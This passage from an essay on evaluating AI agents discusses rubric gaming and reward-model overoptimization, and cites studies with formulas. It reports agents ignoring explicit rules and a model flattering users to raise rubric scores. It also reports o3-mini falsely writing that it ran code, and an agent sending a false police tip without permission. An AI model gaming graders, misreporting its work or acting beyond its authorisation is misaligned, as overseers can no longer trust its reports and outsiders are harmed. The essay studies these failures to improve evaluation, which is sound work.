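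Another experiment found much the same weaknesses. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The paper's authors graded the agents' work in the role of conference reviewers. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to R&D World, each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, and open access to the web.

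*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that both runs ended with more than half the money unspent and hours left, although the agents could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the full budget. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When they reviewed their own work, they identified many of the problems that the expert reviewers later found, but they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored explicit rules.

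The graders had answered the same question themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach and given the findings lower marks, but that doesn't explain unspent money or ignored rules. For anyone writing a standard, the agents' response to criticism is the most useful detail. They could identify what was wrong but left the work unchanged, so they would still have earned credit on a rubric item such as "identifies the limitations of the work".

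### Rubric gaming

The danger grows when developers train a model on a rubric. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a task, an automated judge scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In rubric gaming, the model raises its score by satisfying the wording of the criteria without doing better work.

Under the rubric for the call about the moved flight, an agent could score 9 out of 9 and still overcharge the passenger. It could open the booking history, ignore what was there, offer two earlier flights at full price and read back the new times. The supervisors who wrote "opens the booking history" relied on another competence that all clerks share, since a person who opens a record will normally read it. Training can teach an agent to open the record without reading it, because only opening it earns points.

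Huang and colleagues met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), where they trained a language model with more than 10,000 rubrics. Early in training, the model began to open answers with praise for the user's question and to add passages about how good its own answer was. The researchers examined these outputs, wrote another rubric that penalised such tricks, and used it in the later stages of training. The final model scored about five percentage points higher on open-ended benchmarks than the original model. This defence works against tricks that someone has already noticed, but it would not have helped with one that the researchers also mistook for good writing.

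An older experiment measured how gaming develops. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large scoring model to stand for the truth and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. They then selected or trained a language model's answers to please the smaller scorers. When they picked the best of many answers, true quality followed the formula

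true quality = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects how much the small scorer gets right, and β reflects how fast its errors start to matter. Quality rises until d = α / (2β) and then falls, but the small scorer's marks keep rising, so a developer who watched only those marks would miss the decline.

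Larger scorers and scorers trained on more data gave better results. Penalising the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, another common defence, had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. The scorers were neural networks, so the exact curve may not apply to written rubrics, but a rubric has the same weakness wherever its criteria don't match what makes work good.

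Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the problem now affects users. He describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but it would fit Astra's high benchmark scores and its lower marks from Epoch's human graders. Astra also cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, which is compatible with his description because an agent can please a grader without breaking any rule. A count of violations would miss that behavior.

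### Checking how the agent worked

If an agent can earn credit for work it hasn't done, an evaluator needs to see more than the finished product. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the agent's conduct. For a question about Formula 1 race results, the checklist covers whether the agent searched for the race, opened a source, named the right drivers and used a program to add up their points. An automated judge answers the checklist from the complete record of the agent's messages and tool calls. The compliance score is the share of "yes" answers, with riskier steps weighted more heavily.

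The researchers tried this on 15 public research tasks and five new ones, using models that are now old.

| Model | Compliance, new tasks | Correct, new tasks | Compliance, public tasks | Correct, public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

On the public tasks, o3-mini got one more answer right than GPT-4.1-mini while skipping far more of the required steps. Some of the answers have leaked onto the internet, so an agent can sometimes find the answer without doing the research. On the Formula 1 task, o3-mini also wrote as though it had run code for a calculation when it had run none. A human researcher can lie about having done a calculation too, but few checklists for human researchers include a check that it was actually done.

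The study's 20 tasks are enough to show that such checks are feasible, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the checks are. The judge needs the agent's full record, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get. The checklist can also lower an agent's score for a harmless choice. GPT-4.1 answered the Formula 1 question correctly but added the points without a program, and its score fell to 84 because the researchers had given the use of a program a high weight. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 on the same task but got the answer wrong, so a compliance score can't replace a check of the result.

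### Asking experts what they expect of an agent

Experts who have worked with agents know some of their failings first-hand. To draw on this knowledge, Dong and colleagues first used the 91 rule files to identify 15 kinds of behaviour that engineers wanted from a coding agent. They grouped these under following standards, ensuring quality, solving problems well and collaborating with the user. They then interviewed 15 engineers, most of whom had supervised junior developers and used agents every day. Each engineer drew a map of what matters in software work and discussed how a junior developer and an AI agent would measure up.

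The rule files contain instructions that few managers would give a person. One forbids the agent to start a message with "Great" or "Certainly". Others tell it to leave unrelated code alone, run the tests before presenting work, and offer two to four possible answers whenever it asks a question. Another requires it to update a file of lessons learned after every mistake.

In the interviews, the engineers applied the same values to junior developers and agents, but expected different things of them.

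| Matter | Expected of a junior developer | Expected of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Learns to care about it through mentoring and code review | Takes on tedious work such as unit tests at once |
| Team standards | Picks up unwritten habits from colleagues | Applies written rules and copies the style of nearby code |
| Acting too soon | A phase to grow out of | A technical limitation |
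| Asking for help | Overcomes a reluctance to ask | Recognises missing information and sets out the options |
| Feedback | Accepts criticism and improves | Remembers earlier corrections |

The last row describes the largest difference. A manager can accept a junior's weak first month because the second will be better, so a standard for people can leave a lot to be learned on the job. The engineers saw agents as static tools that improved only when a user gave them more guidance. A standard for such an agent has to include from the start what a person would learn over the first six months, such as the coding habits that one engineer said newcomers pick up by talking to senior colleagues.

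These expectations will soon be out of date. Dong and colleagues collected the rules in July 2025 at a single company and acknowledge that such rules reflect what engineers then thought agents could do. An agent that remembers its past corrections would need different instructions. Expectations also vary with the type of work. In 488 prompts to a tool for trying out new app ideas, users cared more about how the product looked and often told the agent only to act as an expert. Dong and colleagues suggest that some of these users couldn't describe what they wanted in more detail.

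The more serious limitation is that even experts on agents left things out. None of the 15 behaviours concerns honesty towards outsiders or pretending to have done work. The closest is an instruction to limit actions to what the user asked. Dong and colleagues collected rules and opinions instead of specific events, and people asked for their expectations will tend to mention the failures that often annoy them.

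### Collecting incidents from agents

Critical incidents could fill this gap if they came from agents' own work. An airline would collect full records of occasions when an agent did something strikingly good or bad, and ask experienced clerks what the agent should have done. Anthropic's report already contains such incidents. The false police tip, for example, suggests that a rebooking agent, too, should have permission before it sends anything to an outside organisation, and a source for each statement it sends.

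Flanagan relied on observers to notice incidents, and the two-month delay in Philadelphia shows the weakness of that. Someone also has to read a random sample of ordinary runs. If a fault occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, reviewers would need to check about 370 runs if it occurs in 0.8% of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. An agent that handles 10,000 calls a day would make the rarer mistake about ten times a day. Under Flanagan's rule, collection stops once few new behaviours appear, which could happen long before anyone saw that mistake. Automated monitors can search more records than people can, but they detect only faults they were set up to find or that register as unusual.

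### The exemplary professional

A different response is to give the agent a whole person to imitate instead of a list. In its constitution for Claude, a 2026 document on how its models should act and why, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what an ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude differs from such a person. The example standards include doing careful work when nobody will check it, being honest about what one did and didn't do, and staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do.

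Asking a language model what a good clerk would do brings back much of what contrast leaves out. The model was trained on a great deal of text about how conscientious people behave, including things no clerk would mention in an interview. It can use all of this to answer, so nobody has to foresee cases like the police site.

Adjusting the human standard to fit the agent is just as important, because even the best human clerk has never been in the agent's position. The constitution says that Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, remember earlier conversations or pause to consult a colleague. Many people try repeatedly to make it misbehave. Its copies also share the same weights, so they tend to make the same choices, and mistakes repeated across copies compound.

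An airline clerk who waives a fee once for a distressed passenger has used discretion, and a supervisor may approve. An AI agent that does the same will do it on every similar call, so in effect it has changed the airline's policy, and passengers will soon learn what to say to get the waiver. The clerk can also hear whether the distress sounds genuine and ask a colleague at the next desk. It may therefore be better for the agent to pass the call to a human, even if an excellent clerk would have decided alone.

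Stating the standard doesn't ensure that a model meets it. Claude models took the actions described in Anthropic's October report, although Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, dates from before Anthropic published this version of the constitution. The test also works much better for instructing an agent than for evaluating one. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers could each have claimed to describe an exemplary professional. An evaluator would need narrower questions that can be answered from the record, such as whether the agent told the passenger that it couldn't confirm the change.
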